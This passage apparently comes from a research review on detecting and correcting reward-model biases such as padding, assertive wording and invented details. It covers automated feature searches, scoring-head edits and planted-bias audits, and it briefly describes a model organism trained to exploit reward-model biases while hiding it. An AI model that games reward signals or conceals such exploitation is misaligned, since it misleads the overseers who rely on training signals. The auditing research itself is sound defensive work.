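Most of these checks need a named feature, which someone has to think of. Wang and colleagues use a language model for this, giving it several responses to a prompt with their scores and asking it to propose features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. They then use rewritten responses to test whether each feature raises the reward model's score and whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a proxy for people, judges that it makes responses worse. The language model writes variations on the most promising proposals, and the cycle repeats.

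One chain of proposals began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. The chain ended with triple spaces between words, which raised the reward by 0.41, although Claude preferred the text with triple spaces in only 3% of pairs. In a separate test on questions about invented events, adding made-up details raised the reward by 2.52, but Claude preferred the answers with those details only 16% of the time.

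The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. Because the method requires Claude to rate a feature unfavorably, it misses any error that Claude shares with the reward model, much as Adv-RM misses errors shared by its two reward models. Wang and colleagues ran it on only one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show whether other models have the same biases. An auditor could adapt the search to find shared errors by looking for features that every ensemble member rewards but people dislike.

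He et al. train a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. Given two responses and the reward model's preference between them, the explainer names features that might explain the preference. A second language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls, and the explainer learns from these results.

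On 300 new pairs per reward model, 41% to 48% of the features named by the best explainers passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of those named by GPT-4o. If each test were a coin flip, 25% would pass both. Unrelated edits would probably pass more often than that because of the selection effect, since the scores determine which response gets which edit. Unrelated edits of the same size would therefore be a better baseline. A judge who saw only the named feature could match it to the higher-scoring response 86% to 92% of the time, so many features described that response without reliably affecting its score.

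He and colleagues ran these tests on reward models built on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, but the six biases they name come from 50 pairs scored by the Mistral-based model. The six are padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, widening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. It is doubtful whether the last is a bias, since a reader may well want a precise range.

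They then trained all three reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer showed such biases. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose by 7.6 points for the Llama-based model, 8.5 for the Mistral-based one and 1.0 for the Qwen-based one. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of each gain, so the gains are weak evidence that the three models shared the biases.

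### Editing the scoring head

*BiasReducer* starts from a fixed list of attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and edits the reward model instead of the text. The final score is w·h + b, where h is the network's internal summary of the text and w the weights of the scoring head. For each attribute, the method finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and replaces w with

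w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

At λ = 1, this removes all of the head's weight along C. λ is chosen separately for each attribute, which limits the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

The tests covered five reward models from four base families. One benchmark consists of pairs in which style conflicts with the answer that people preferred. Before editing, the five models chose the preferred answer in 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of pairs, and the edits raised the average by 18 points. Four of the five were wrong more often than right, which is good evidence that errors about style are widespread. But the benchmark deliberately uses difficult pairs, and a low score doesn't show that the same attribute misled every model.

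*BiasReducer* selects edits for a new dataset using only the responses and their scores. This can show that a score depends on length, but not whether people wanted it to. Some errors may also be hard to separate from something useful. Fein and colleagues tried a similar edit to reduce agreement with users, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

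*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two reward models built on Llama 3 models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork penalised confidence and formatting, whereas ArmoRM rewarded them. Both models strongly penalised sycophancy. Each result rests on only two pairs of answers, so these are hypotheses to test on a larger sample. Better evidence that biases are shared comes from studies like Fein and colleagues', in which researchers chose the features in advance and tested them on several models.

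### Tests with a planted bias

To measure how often comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring texts gives the right answer, a researcher has to plant a bias so that the right answer is known beforehand. Nobody appears to have planted one in a reward model ensemble and then checked whether comparing the members' extreme texts reveals it.

Wang and colleagues come closest. They made two versions of one reward model's score, one with a bonus for a chosen feature and one with an equal penalty, and added random noise to both. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. A language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, though this may be partly because it would have proposed such familiar features anyway. It did best when some sampled responses had the feature and others lacked it. Each condition had only ten trials,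 and the test covers only the first step of their search. The bias was also added by formula instead of learned from data.

Other planted-bias tests use ordinary language models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit reward model biases while hiding that it does so. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens on which two language models' scores differ most, which closely resembles comparing extreme tokens. Researchers had fine-tuned one of the two models to hold dozens of false beliefs about reward models, such as that they prefer recipes with chocolate. The method found tokens including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language in another of the beliefs. It helped that only one model had been fine-tuned this way, because a bias planted in every member of an ensemble would leave no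 such difference between the models.

Success also depends on which bias the researcher plants. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent found biases about race most easily and biases about age least easily. With one age-biased model, the agent scored 3.0 to 3.3 out of 5 using ordinary questioning. When it could also steer the model's internal activations, it scored 1 every time. In those runs, it followed a false lead about lithium and never varied the patient's age.

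False alarms matter as much as missed biases. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. If sessions were independent, someone who ran ten sessions and believed any positive result would report this bias about 94% of the time.

A proper test for reward models would use three ensembles: one with a bias in a single member's preference data, one with the same bias in every member's data, and one without it. The comparison should find a quirk in the first and a shared preference in the second. Anything it reports in the third would count toward the false-alarm rate. The second ensemble would also test whether the outside checks can identify the shared preference as an error.

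### Crossing seeds, base models and datasets

The outside checks show whether people want reward models to have a given preference. To find where the preference came from, an auditor can add seeds to the earlier design, which combines every base model with every dataset. Two base families, two preference datasets and three fine-tuning seeds make 12 reward models, or 24 with two pretraining seeds per family.

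| Models that have the preference | Likely source |
|---|---|
| One model only | Its fine-tuning seed |
| All models from one pretraining run, but not those from another run in the same family | The pretraining seed |
| All models in one family, with both datasets | Something common to that family, such as its architecture, text or later tuning |
| All models trained on one dataset, in both families | That dataset |
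| Only models that combine one family with one dataset | An inherited tendency that this dataset strengthens or the other removes |
| All models | What raters generally want, or an error common to the datasets or the web text |

The case in the last row requires the outside checks. The two datasets should have different prompts, raters and response writers. The auditor should also check them for overlap, because public collections often include the same smaller datasets. The Skywork collection, for example, includes HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard.

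Crossing the factors lets each model contribute to more than one comparison. In the 12-model design, comparing the six models trained on each dataset estimates the effect of the data, and regrouping the same 12 models by family estimates the effect of the family. If seeds alone give scores a standard deviation of s, the difference between the means of two groups of six has a standard error of 0.58s. With one seed per combination, the standard error would be 1.0s.

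Repeating pretraining with a new seed takes far more computation than repeating fine-tuning. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A pass over 80,000 preference pairs with responses of 500 tokens covers about 80 million, so at the same model size one fine-tuning run takes roughly 1/190,000 of the computation. Fine-tuning all 12 reward models would take less than 0.01% of the computation for one pretraining run. Most teams could therefore vary the pretraining seed only with small published models such as the T5 set.

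### What a team with one base model can learn

A team that has only one base model can still train it on two datasets with three seeds each. By comparing the six reward models, the team can distinguish chance effects of fine-tuning from effects of the data, but a preference shared by all six could come from the base model or from something common to both datasets.

The team can compare the probabilities that the base model assigns to two versions of an answer, one with the feature that the reward models prefer and one without it. If the version with the feature is already more probable before any preference training, the reward models may have inherited the preference. The team can also retrain the reward models on data in which the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. If the preference remains, the feature's frequency in the original data probably didn't fully explain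 it.

Christian and colleagues have published the training code and saved checkpoints from their controlled experiments, so a team can score its own extreme texts with reward models from other families without training any. If the team uses the same preference data and settings for its own reward models, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the base model. The comparison still can't show whether a second pretraining run of the team's own base model would have produced the same preference.

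If people reject a preference that the reward models share, the team can use extra preference pairs to train against it without knowing its source. It then needs to retest other features, because correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns.
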